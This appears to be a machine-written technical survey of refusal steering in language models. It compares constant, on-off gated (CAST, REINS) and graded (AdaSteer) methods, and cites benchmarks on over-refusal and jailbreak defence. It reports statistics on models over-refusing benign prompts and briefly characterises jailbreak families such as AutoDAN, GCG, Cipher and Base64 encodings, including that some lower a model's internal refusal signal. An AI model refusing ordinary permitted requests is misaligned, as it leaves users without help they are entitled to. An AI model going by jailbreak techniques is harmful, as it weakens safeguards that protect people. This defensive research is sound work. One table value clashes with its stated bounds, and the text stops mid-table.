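# Setting the strength of refusal steering by a probe score or projection instead of an on-off switch

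## Refusal steering and its strength coefficient

Refusal steering is a way to make a language model decline harmful requests by altering its internal state while it runs, without changing its trained weights. At one or more points in the computation, the method adds a fixed vector that pushes the model towards refusing. A number called the coefficient, or strength, sets the size of the push. In the simplest version, every prompt, including harmless ones, gets the same push. Researchers have also proposed setting the strength separately for each prompt. One method turns steering fully on when a prompt looks harmful enough. Others vary the strength with the prompt's position in the model's internal space, or with a classifier's estimate of the probability of harm. Another applies no steering where the model already behaves well, and otherwise only as much as the case requires.

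### Activations and the refusal direction

A chat model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token.

The standard recipe for a refusal vector comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given layer and token position they averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

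v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This vector is a difference of means. There is one candidate for each layer and each position among the template tokens that the chat format places after the user's text. The researchers tested all the candidates on a small validation set and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when erased and best produced refusal when added, with little other change in behaviour. A vector used in this way is called a steering vector, and the line this one points along is the refusal direction. When the researchers added the vector, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

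The single direction is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate vector for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to requests with missing information. Most pairs of these vectors in Gemma-2-9B had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark paper on multilingual safety, describes other work that found cones of directions that can control refusal.

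The choice of direction matters little when choosing the strength. It affects how a model phrases its refusal, but whether the model refuses depends mostly on how strongly it is steered. When Joad and colleagues steered along their 11 directions, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose in nearly the same proportion whichever direction they used. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found something similar inside the network, where vectors from three different training methods acted through circuits that overlapped by about 90% or more, though the vectors themselves were not very alike.

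### What the coefficient does

Write h for the original activation, h' for the steered one and α for the coefficient. Steering is then

h' = h + αv

and the same formula appears in nearly all of this literature, for instance in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026). A positive α pushes towards refusal, a negative one towards compliance.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the effect. Suppose h = (1, −2, 3) and the steering vector is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one. The projection of h on v measures how far h lies along that direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, 0.6 − 1.6 + 0 = −1. With α = 2, the steered activation is (2.2, −0.4, 3) and its projection is 1.32 − 0.32 = 1. With α = 5, the projection is 4. Each unit of α raises the projection by one and leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged.

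That one-for-one relation holds only for a vector of length one. Arditi and colleagues added the raw difference of means, so a coefficient of 1 shifts the activation by the full distance between the harmless and harmful averages. Joad and colleagues rescaled their vectors to length one and needed α = 100 for Gemma-2-9B but only 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. A coefficient is nearly meaningless without its model, layer and vector length, so methods have to be compared by the behaviour they produce.

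### Probes and gates

To vary the push, a method needs a number that tells prompts apart. A projection is one such number. The other common choice is the output of a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, say harmful and benign. It multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

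p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe's raw score is w·h + b, and p(h) is its estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. Apart from scale and the constant b, the raw score is the projection of h onto the direction w. A probe learns w by separating labelled examples, while a difference of means requires only subtracting one mean from the other.

A gate is a function g that turns the score into a multiplier between 0 and 1. With it the steering formula becomes

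h' = h + α g(h) v

Constant steering keeps g at 1. A switch uses a threshold to set g to either 0 or 1; the best-known example is conditional activation steering (CAST). A graded gate can also take any value in between. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded gate to blend (1 − g) parts of the original activation with g parts of the steered one. If the steering method adds αv, the blend is equivalent to adding gαv. The paper's method sets g to a probe's probability and recomputes it for every token at every steered layer, whereas other methods use one value for the whole prompt. Its main task is reducing toxic text, not refusal.

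The next table shows the push α g(h) that four invented prompts would receive with α = 2.

| Probe's probability of harm | Constant | Switch at 0.5 | Graded gate, g = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.45 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The switch and the graded gate nearly agree on the clear cases in the top and bottom rows. In the two middle rows, the prompts have nearly the same probe score, but the switch steers one fully and the other not at all, while the graded gate steers both at about half strength. Whether half strength has a useful effect on the answer depends on how refusal responds to steering strength.

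### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Early work tended to treat the refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness too. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from its tendency to refuse it.

They compared activations at two token positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the full prompt, including the template tokens. They used both harmful and harmless instructions, some of each refused by the model and some answered. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even if the model answered it. Harmful requests that the model answered moved close to the answered harmless ones at the end of the full prompt, where activations grouped by whether the model refused. The harmfulness direction is the difference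 between the centres of the harmful and harmless groups at the earlier position.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each instruction, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

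In the discussion below the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out a weakness in the test: answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name, and that the direction may only elicit refusal words. This weakens the claim that they found a decision to refuse, but has less effect on the claim that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. Later work such as *HARC* (2026), which fine-tunes models to tie the two together, assumes that they are separate to begin with.

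The distinction affects which signal a gate should use. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a harmful request past a model's safety training, and Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. A gate whose strength rises with the refusal signal would therefore steer these prompts too weakly. A gate that uses the harmfulness signal should do better. The same researchers built a detector from that signal, and on the model Qwen2 it recognised 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to flag unsafe text. But they also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does, so a probe trained on a narrow set of harms may well miss others.

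### Why one constant is not enough

A prompt's required dose is the smallest coefficient that changes the model's response to it. A constant α has to be at least as large as the highest required dose among the harmful prompts the model should refuse, and the same α also applies to every benign prompt.

On Llama-3.1-8B, some jailbreak prompts lie further from refusal along the refusal direction than harmless prompts do. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method that sets strength from positions along two directions, reports where prompts that the model answered lie on the refusal direction. Jailbreaks from an automated attack called AutoDAN averaged about −75 on the paper's scale, and benign prompts with alarming words averaged about −41. If refusal begins at the same point for both, a push just large enough to bring the average AutoDAN prompt to that point would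 carry the average benign prompt about 34 units past it.

Tuning the constant reduces over-refusal, the refusal of benign prompts, but doesn't eliminate it. Joad and colleagues chose the smallest α that gave at least 90% refusal on harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal under a limit. On a test set that deliberately included hard harmful and benign prompts, the two refusal rates still rose together towards saturation. *PatchBench* (2026) used constant refusal steering as a control, also with a tuned strength, and found high refusal on harmful prompts but noticeably worse performance on benign ones.

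### Borderline prompts and the tests built from them

The effects of a badly set coefficient are most visible on borderline prompts, which lie close to the boundary between what a model should refuse and what it should answer. Many are plainly benign to a human reader but contain a word that can suggest harm, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" or "How can I kill a Python process?", a programmer's question about stopping a program.

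*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes both kinds of wording. It is a hand-written set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ from them as little as possible, such as "kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process". The unsafe prompts help identify models that score well on the safe ones by answering everything. Röttger and colleagues sorted responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which mixes the two. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%.

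Shi, Wang and colleagues introduced OKTest in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024). It has 300 safe questions that GPT-4 wrote using a list of harmful words and the researchers checked by hand. They traced over-refusal to a shortcut in which the models gave a word like "kill" about the same weight in safe and unsafe sentences.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. One language model wrote toxic requests and rewrote them into harmless ones that still looked suspect, and a vote of three other models filtered out those that remained toxic. The dataset has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 toxic prompts as a check. Cui and colleagues calculate that if one prompt in ten was toxic before filtering, about 1.8% of those that pass still are. Across 32 models, they found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting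 toxic prompts and rejecting safe ones, so the trade-off that a constant α produces also occurs in unsteered models.

XSTest and OKTest are now easy for commercial models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six of them in August 2026 and found refusal rates of 0.4 to 2.8% on XSTest and 0.3 to 1.7% on OKTest. The models still refused 6.2 to 32.8% of prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench. The total was higher for Claude Opus 5 because a separate filter run by the provider blocked another 17.4% of the prompts, which steering the model's activations would not prevent.

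Models also still over-refuse in specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes biology prompts written to be legitimate research requests, and three models refused more than half of them. GPT-5.5 refused the benign tier more often (57.9%) than the borderline tier (51.9%). Steering research mostly uses smaller open models, which can still improve somewhat on XSTest and OKTest, but a gain of a point or two on these tests is weak evidence of improvement on harder prompts.

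### How researchers score the results

*AdaSteer* reports three measures that recur in this literature. The defence success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that fail, as judged by GPT-4o. The compliance rate is the share of safe prompts that get a fully compliant answer, so a partial refusal lowers it. The win rate compares the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's answers, and 50% means the two do equally well.

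Jailbreak Antidote, one of the fixed-coefficient methods in its comparison, shows why all three are necessary. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the defence success rate against AutoDAN from 30% to 100%, but the rate fell from 67% to 44% against harmful requests translated into other languages. Average compliance on XSTest and OKTest fell from 94.4% to 91.5%, and the win rate fell to 45.9%.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Some studies, including *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Jordan compared this method with the verdicts of two judge models over the whole prompt collection. Phrase-matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, phrase-matching undercounted refusals, at 7.0% compared with 11.5%. Partial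 steering could plausibly produce more answers that mix refusal phrases with compliance, which makes phrase-matching a poor way to measure its effects.

A single pair of safety and usefulness scores can also make a method look better just because it steers more strongly or more weakly than its rival. Running each method at many strengths and plotting safety against usefulness avoids this problem. The Pareto front is the set of results for which no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compare methods this way for toxicity. A graded gate is worth its extra complexity only if its front lies beyond that of a well-tuned on-off switch.

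## The view that steering should be switched on or off

The first argument for a switch is that it leaves the model's answers unchanged on prompts it doesn't steer, because h' equals h when the gate g is 0. A gate that follows a probe's probability always steers a little. The logistic function never quite reaches 0, so even a request for a soup recipe gets a small push towards refusal.

With an on-off switch, steering can only damage answers to prompts that turn it on, and the operator can count those. This guarantee matters most when users rarely ask for anything harmful. The operator can also log the score, the threshold and whether steering was on for each prompt. If a user complains about a refusal, the log shows whether steering was involved. Once the operator has chosen the vectors, layers and strength, only the threshold is left to tune.

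### How CAST works

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. CAST uses an ordinary steering vector, called the behaviour vector, to induce refusal, and a condition vector, c, to recognise the prompts that should trigger it.

To build the behaviour vector, the researchers took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks, and attached typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. For the condition vector, they had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, 4,050 in all, and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. They then ran principal component analysis on the activations from each set of pairs to find the direction in which the activations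 vary most, and used that direction as the vector for each layer.

When a prompt arrives, the model reads all of it in one pass before writing anything. During that pass, CAST takes the activation h at one chosen layer and computes the cosine similarity between h and the part of h that lies along c. The algebra reduces to

s = |h·c| / (|h| |c|)

With h = (1, −2, 3) and c = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is −1, the length of h is about 3.74, and s is about 0.27. The researchers' implementation also applies tanh, a squashing function, to the part along c, which changes the exact values.

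The score shows how close h lies to the line through c, but not which way it points along that line. Harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones at some layers and lower at others, so CAST needs a threshold and a rule for whether the gate opens above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the gate opens when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048. For the smaller Qwen 1.5 model, it opens when the score at layer 8 is above 0.031.

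If the prompt triggers steering, CAST adds the behaviour vector at full strength for every token of the answer. In Hermes 2 Pro, the coefficient is 1.7, at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24. CAST doesn't repeat the check while the model generates the answer, which saves compute, but it means that a harmless-looking prompt that leads to a harmful answer isn't steered.

Yes-or-no conditions also combine easily into rules. Lee and colleagues give the example "if input is about hate speech or adult content, then refuse". Reversing the comparison steers exactly the prompts that the original rule did not, so a health assistant can refuse everything except health questions without a list of forbidden topics. This works best for a topic that is clearly distinct from others. Restricting a model to hate speech blocked other subjects more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

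### Fitting the threshold with F1

CAST's threshold comes from a grid search. The code records every training prompt's score at each candidate layer, tries many combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction, and keeps the one with the highest F1. This measure combines precision, the share of gate openings that are for harmful prompts, with recall, the share of harmful prompts for which the gate opens:

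F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lee and colleagues limited the search to the first half of the layers. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on selective refusal that uses CAST as a comparison method, followed much the same procedure, with a limit of 15 layers. Lee and colleagues set the steering strength and the layers that receive the behaviour vector by hand. So the claim that a switch has only one number to tune is true of running CAST, but not of setting it up. The thresholds also don't carry over between models. Useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

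F1 also depends on the proportion of prompts that are harmful. Suppose a gate opens for 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. On a training set with equal numbers of each, its precision is about 95% and its F1 is about 0.92. If only one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the same gate has a precision of about 15% and an F1 of about 0.26. A threshold that is best on balanced training data is therefore probably too loose for a service with mostly harmless traffic.

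### CAST's effect on refusal rates

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. None of the prompts had appeared in training. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of four models refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
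|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

Constant steering made the small Qwen model decline to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST it answered, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. But some harmful prompts don't trigger CAST's switch. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate on harmful prompts was about 15 points lower with CAST than with constant steering. Danube 3 refused only 77% of harmful prompts even with constant steering, so a better switch would help little without a better behaviour vector or strength.

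Signal detection theory offers a way to check that CAST does more than find a milder setting. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to separate how readily a model refuses from how well its refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The second quantity is

d' = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

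where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For Hermes 2 Pro, the figures in the table give a d' of about 1.5 without steering, 0.7 with constant steering and 2.9 with CAST. Constant steering made the model refuse more but discriminate worse. The switch improved discrimination because the condition vector supplied information that the model's own refusals did not reflect.

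The test was easy, though. The harmless prompts, such as "Create two questions related to computer networking", came from the same collection as the harmless training data, and few were borderline. The harmful refusal rates are also probably too high in all three conditions, because Lee and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "sorry", "illegal", "violence" and "harmful". A compliant answer to a violent request could easily contain one of these.

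In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a much worse result on prompts unlike the training data. They ran CAST's grid search on Llama-3.1-8B, which produced a gate at layer 13 that opened for many ordinary mathematics questions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on that model and from 82.9% to 1.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. Kwon and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and a more careful setup might have done better. But accuracy could hardly have fallen that far unless the gate had opened for nearly every question, and the guarantee about untouched prompts doesn't help a user whose prompts all open the gate.

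### A budget for false openings

F1 counts a missed harmful prompt and a false opening as equally bad. An operator who cares more about false openings can instead set a limit on them. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for REINS-Gate, the switch in their paper *REINS*. They chose the threshold that opened the gate for the largest number of harmful prompts while opening it for no more than 10% of harmless calibration prompts.

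The score comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. Ding and colleagues averaged each feature over a prompt's tokens and found the 256 features that differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. A new prompt's score is its cosine similarity with that pattern of differences. The steering is more complicated than adding a vector, since it turns off features that support a harmful answer and strengthens others that go with refusal.

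On Qwen3.5-4B, the gate turned steering on for 99.3% of harmful test prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones. The harmful prompts hid their purpose inside a plausible task, and the unsteered model gave harmful responses to 90.3% of them. Constant steering reduced that to 26.3% and gated steering to 26.7%, so gating kept almost all of the benefit. On general multiple-choice questions, constant steering changed 26.4% of the model's answers, compared with 0.1% for gated steering.

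Ding and colleagues also wrote a safe counterpart to each harmful prompt. For example, a request for ways to feed untraceable money into a film's crowdfunding campaign is paired with a question about how independent filmmakers build support legitimately. The model refused 3.7% of the safe counterparts without steering, 22.3% under constant steering and 4.7% with the gate. This is a harder test than Alpaca instructions, but the gate had two advantages. Its calibration data included other pairs from the same source, and in the published examples the safe prompt is usually much shorter than the harmful one, so a gate could separate many such pairs without detecting harm.

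Gating doesn't always preserve so much of the effect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied abstention (a model saying that it doesn't know) rather than refusal. Before the experiment, they set a standard for steering only the questions that a probe flagged. It had to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on one class of wrong answers and cause at most half as many needless abstentions on questions the model had right. The gate protected correct answers, but it met the full standard in only one of three models.

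A false-opening limit that is met on calibration data can still be exceeded in use. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which studies language models used as classifiers, gives the example of an email filter meant to flag 1% of legitimate messages, which sends 500 a day to human reviewers. If the true rate is 1.5%, the reviewers get 750. The paper proposes conformal calibration, which compares each new score with the scores of known harmless examples. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, a gate would open only if no more than nine of them scored at least as high as the new prompt. The false-opening rate then stays within the limit on average, whatever the shape of the score distribution, provided that new harmless prompts come from the same source as the calibration examples. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) applies a related technique to a method that filters the model's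 output tokens instead of steering its activations. Neither technique would have protected CAST from the mathematics questions unless the calibration set had included mathematics.

### Zero as the threshold

Kwon and colleagues tried to avoid fitting a threshold. Their gate computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's last-token activation and the refusal direction at every layer, and turns steering on if the average is positive. They built the refusal direction from harmful prompts only, by subtracting the mean activation for prompts the model answered from the mean for prompts it refused.

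To check the choice of zero, they moved the threshold in steps of 0.1 and measured how well the gate separated harmful prompts from benign ones.

| Threshold | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B recall | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 74.4% | 96.7% | 44.1% | 96.7% |
| 0 | 89.5% | 76.5% | 92.0% | 80.6% |
| +0.1 | 86.1% | 67.4% | 83.9% | 59.3% |
| +0.2 | 81.4% | 56.3% | 61.0% | 1.0% |

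A threshold of zero had the best accuracy on both models, but the tested values are too far apart to show that it is the best value. Accuracy can also be very sensitive to the threshold, since lowering it by one step on Qwen halves the accuracy. The geometry doesn't favor zero either, because the midpoint between the two groups can lie at any value along the difference-of-means direction. When Kwon and colleagues used only the layer where they steer Qwen, a threshold of zero opened the gate for practically every prompt. Using only the last layer gave slightly higher accuracy than averaging on both models, at 90.2% on Llama and 93.1% on Qwen, but they chose the average because it opened the gate for fewer benign prompts. They don't claim that zero is the best threshold in general.

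This gate also opens when the model already leans towards refusing. That suits ALTSTEER, which is meant to add explanations and safe alternatives to refusals. On AdvBench's harmful prompts, it raised the share of Llama's responses that offered an alternative from 12.9% to 79.8%, while the refusal rate fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. A gate meant to catch jailbreaks would need a different signal, because some jailbreaks work by lowering the one this gate measures.

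### When scores shift between languages

A threshold can also fail because the same request gets a different score in another language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of training text, but 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harmfulness direction from the first group of languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the second, but the harmful prompts scored lower there, so a threshold set on the first group could miss them.

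One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold. With 32 of each, a switch that Aziz and colleagues designed produced a gap of 54.5 percentage points between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 33.6 for CAST with the same examples. Llama gained from the examples in the new language, while Qwen and Gemma improved even with a threshold from the well-resourced languages. The design loses one advantage of a switch, because it removes the harmfulness direction from prompts it classes as harmless instead of leaving them alone. A shift in scores would affect a graded gate too, making it steer too weakly on the same prompts.

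### Similar prompts on opposite sides of the threshold

The main objection to a switch is that two nearly identical prompts can get opposite treatment, perhaps because of a trivial difference in wording. Mistakes are also most common near the threshold. For this reason, Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, train models to keep their outputs away from a safety filter's decision boundary. They add that a system is easier to audit when fewer outcomes depend on borderline judgments. A log of switch decisions is therefore less informative if many scores lie close to the threshold.

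A switch's mistakes can also be serious. Under constant steering, six of Lee and colleagues' seven models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts, and they would refuse at roughly the same rate when a switch wrongly turned steering on for harmless prompts.

Defenders of the switch can reply that any refusal policy must draw a line. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives the example of a service that should refuse requests for political manipulation and answer every other question about politics. The ideal policy there is a sharp split, and a trained model's smoother behaviour is a defect because it causes refusals of benign prompts near the boundary. Unsteered models already come close to on-off behaviour in one respect. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found at most one request per model with a true refusal rate between 40% and 60%, so an unsteered model may well refuse one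 prompt and answer a similar one.

The reply is right about answers but doesn't settle how to set the strength. Under a graded gate, most prompts would still end in either a refusal or an answer, and the model would refuse once the push reached a prompt's required dose. The outcome would then depend on how close the model already was to refusing, as well as on the score. A switch doesn't account for that closeness. If a benign prompt and a harmful one have the same score but the harmful one needs a smaller push, an intermediate strength can make the model refuse only the harmful one, while a switch has to steer both or neither. If their required doses are also the same, a graded gate does no better, and only a more accurate score would help.

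## The view that strength should follow position along refusal and harmfulness directions

A prompt's projection on the refusal direction gives a rough estimate of how close the model is to refusing it. AdaSteer, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the 2025 EMNLP conference, uses that projection to set the steering strength. The further a prompt lies from refusal, the more strongly AdaSteer steers.

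On its own, this rule could push harmless requests strongly towards refusal, since they can also lie far from refusal because nothing in them calls for it. AdaSteer therefore uses a second projection, on a harmfulness direction, to push harmless prompts back towards an answer. The net push on a prompt can be negative, which steers the model away from refusal. A gate between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so at best it leaves the model's existing over-refusals unchanged.

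### Two directions with a shared origin

Zhao and colleagues (a different team from Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who separated the harmfulness and refusal signals) start with harmful prompts that the model refuses, harmful prompts that it answers, and benign prompts that it answers. At every layer they average the last-token activations of each group. Write μ_r for the average over refused harmful prompts, μ_c for answered harmful prompts and μ_b for answered benign prompts. The refusal direction d_RD and the harmfulness direction d_HD are then

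d_RD = μ_r − μ_c

d_HD = μ_b − μ_c

The two groups of prompts that Arditi and colleagues compared usually differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them. AdaSteer holds one of these properties fixed in each comparison. It finds its refusal direction by comparing only harmful prompts, and its harmfulness direction, d_HD, by comparing only prompts that the model answers. Despite its name, d_HD points towards the benign side, so a higher position along it means a safer prompt.

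A prompt's position on each direction is its projection, measured from the average answered harmful prompt:

pos_RD = (h − μ_c) · d_RD

pos_HD = (h − μ_c) · d_HD

Suppose activations had only two entries, with μ_c = (1, 1), μ_r = (4, 1) and μ_b = (0, 3). Then d_RD = (3, 0) and d_HD = (−1, 2). A new prompt with activation (−1, 2) differs from μ_c by (−2, 1), so its pos_RD is −6 and its pos_HD is 4. It is further from refusal and further towards the benign side than the average answered harmful prompt. These formulas don't scale either direction to length one, so positions can't be compared across models.

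The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and three similar collections, and the benign ones from OR-Bench. Well-trained models answer few plainly worded harmful requests, so the averages were taken over very few prompts: 15 per group for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Gemma-2-9B. Zhao and colleagues were surprised that so few were enough. An average of five vectors with thousands of entries each is bound to be noisy, even if it steers well.

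AdaSteer also measures both positions at the last token of the full prompt, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmful requests the model answered lie close to harmless ones it answered. If that holds for the models here, the two groups AdaSteer has to separate are hard to tell apart where it measures harmfulness.

### The Rejection Law and the Harmfulness Law

Zhao and colleagues report two regularities, one of which is the Rejection Law. It states that a prompt further from refusal along d_RD needs a larger refusal coefficient, λ_r, before the model refuses it. They describe the relationship as almost linear.

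Simple geometry predicts a straight line. Suppose the model refuses any prompt whose position reaches some value T. Adding λ_r d_RD to the activation raises pos_RD by λ_r |d_RD|², so the required dose is

λ_r = (T − pos_RD) / |d_RD|²

In the two-entry example, |d_RD|² is 9. If refusal began at a position of T = 3, the prompt at −6 would need a coefficient of 1, and a prompt at 0 would need 1/3. The argument assumes that T is the same for every prompt and that steering happens at one layer. AdaSteer steers all layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the linear relation between position and coefficient is at best an approximation.

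The paper also states that, under the Rejection Law, kinds of jailbreak that lie further from refusal should be harder for the unsteered model to resist. The law therefore predicts a positive rank correlation between average position and unsteered defence success. Across the paper's seven attacks, its published figures give a correlation of about 0.64 on Llama, 0.21 on Qwen and −0.54 on Gemma. Seven attacks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the positions cover only the prompts that each model answered. But on Gemma the trend runs opposite to the prediction. GCG, which appends a string of tokens found by automated search, lies furthest from refusal there, yet it is the attack that unsteered Gemma resists best, with 90% defence success.

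Under the Harmfulness Law, prompts further towards the benign side are supposed to require a larger compliance coefficient, λ_c, which sets the push towards answering. No similar geometry supports this. If anything, a plainly benign prompt should need less of a push than one that looks suspicious.

The law makes more sense as a policy that lets an operator apply more compliance steering to prompts that look safer. Zhao and colleagues similarly write in their introduction of how much steering "should" be applied. Their fitting procedure, however, uses the amount each prompt needs, which can differ from the amount that should be applied.

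### From recorded doses to a formula

To fit λ_r, the researchers took harmful prompts that the model answered, steered them at various strengths and recorded the strength that produced a refusal. They paired each strength with the prompt's original position and fitted

λ_r = w_r · pos_RD + b_r

With this refusal steering turned on, they collected benign OR-Bench prompts that the model now wrongly refused. They raised λ_c until the model answered each one, and fitted

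λ_c = w_c · pos_HD + b_c

They call both fits logistic regression, but the formulas are linear and omit the logistic function that would turn a probe's raw score into a probability.

A grid search then adjusted the constants on a validation set, which contained four popular jailbreak scripts and the OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the researchers had not used to find the directions. The final constants therefore reflect both the recorded doses and how well steering worked on the validation set, which makes it hard to credit AdaSteer's results to the two laws alone.

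Finally, Zhao and colleagues cut off both coefficients at upper and lower bounds, because extreme values can make the model's output break down. The appendix gives these settings:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_r before bounds | −0.02 pos_RD − 1.2 | −0.01 pos_RD + 1.4 | −0.004 pos_RD + 0.14 |
| Bounds on λ_r | 0.08 to 0.22 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Layer for pos_RD | 8 | 5 | 12 |
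| λ_c before bounds | 0.017 pos_HD + 0.25 | −0.06 pos_HD + 2.7 | 0.01 pos_HD − 0.5 |
| Bounds on λ_c | −0.5 to 0.25 | −0.6 to 0.4 | −0.06 to 0.02 |
| Layer for pos_HD | 13 | 13 | 19 |

(The appendix has Qwen's upper and lower bounds on λ_r the wrong way round.)

AdaSteer reads each position at one layer but steers at every layer and token. Because steering starts before the model reaches layer 13, the positions have to come from an earlier, unsteered pass over the prompt.

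The appendix's rule for choosing the refusal layer also looks reversed. To spare benign prompts, it calls for a layer where they have lower refusal positions than harmful prompts. But with a negative w_r, lower positions get stronger refusal steering. In the published averages for Llama and Gemma, benign prompts mostly have the higher positions, as the method needs.

The early refusal layers are another concern, because a reading at Qwen's layer 5 may capture features of the prompt that predict refusal rather than the refusal itself. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) measured how much a multilingual model's activations changed when it refused, and found a change of size 2.2 at layer 4 and 81.7 at layer 18. The comparison with Qwen is loose, since activations generally grow with depth and the models differ.

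### The coefficients that Llama's prompts receive

The next table gives average positions and coefficients on Llama-3.1-8B for prompts that the unsteered model answered. The last three rows are benign.

| Prompts | pos_RD | λ_r | pos_HD | λ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (a role-play script) | −71.77 | −0.21 | −17.51 | 0.02 |
| AutoDAN (scripts evolved by a genetic algorithm) | −74.84 | 0.22 | −17.36 | 0.03 |
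| Cipher (encoded requests) | −72.16 | 0.20 | −12.78 | 0.10 |
| GCG | −26.36 | 0.08 | −17.01 | 0.01 |
| Jailbroken (Base64 and similar tricks) | −63.80 | 0.14 | −15.36 | 0.05 |
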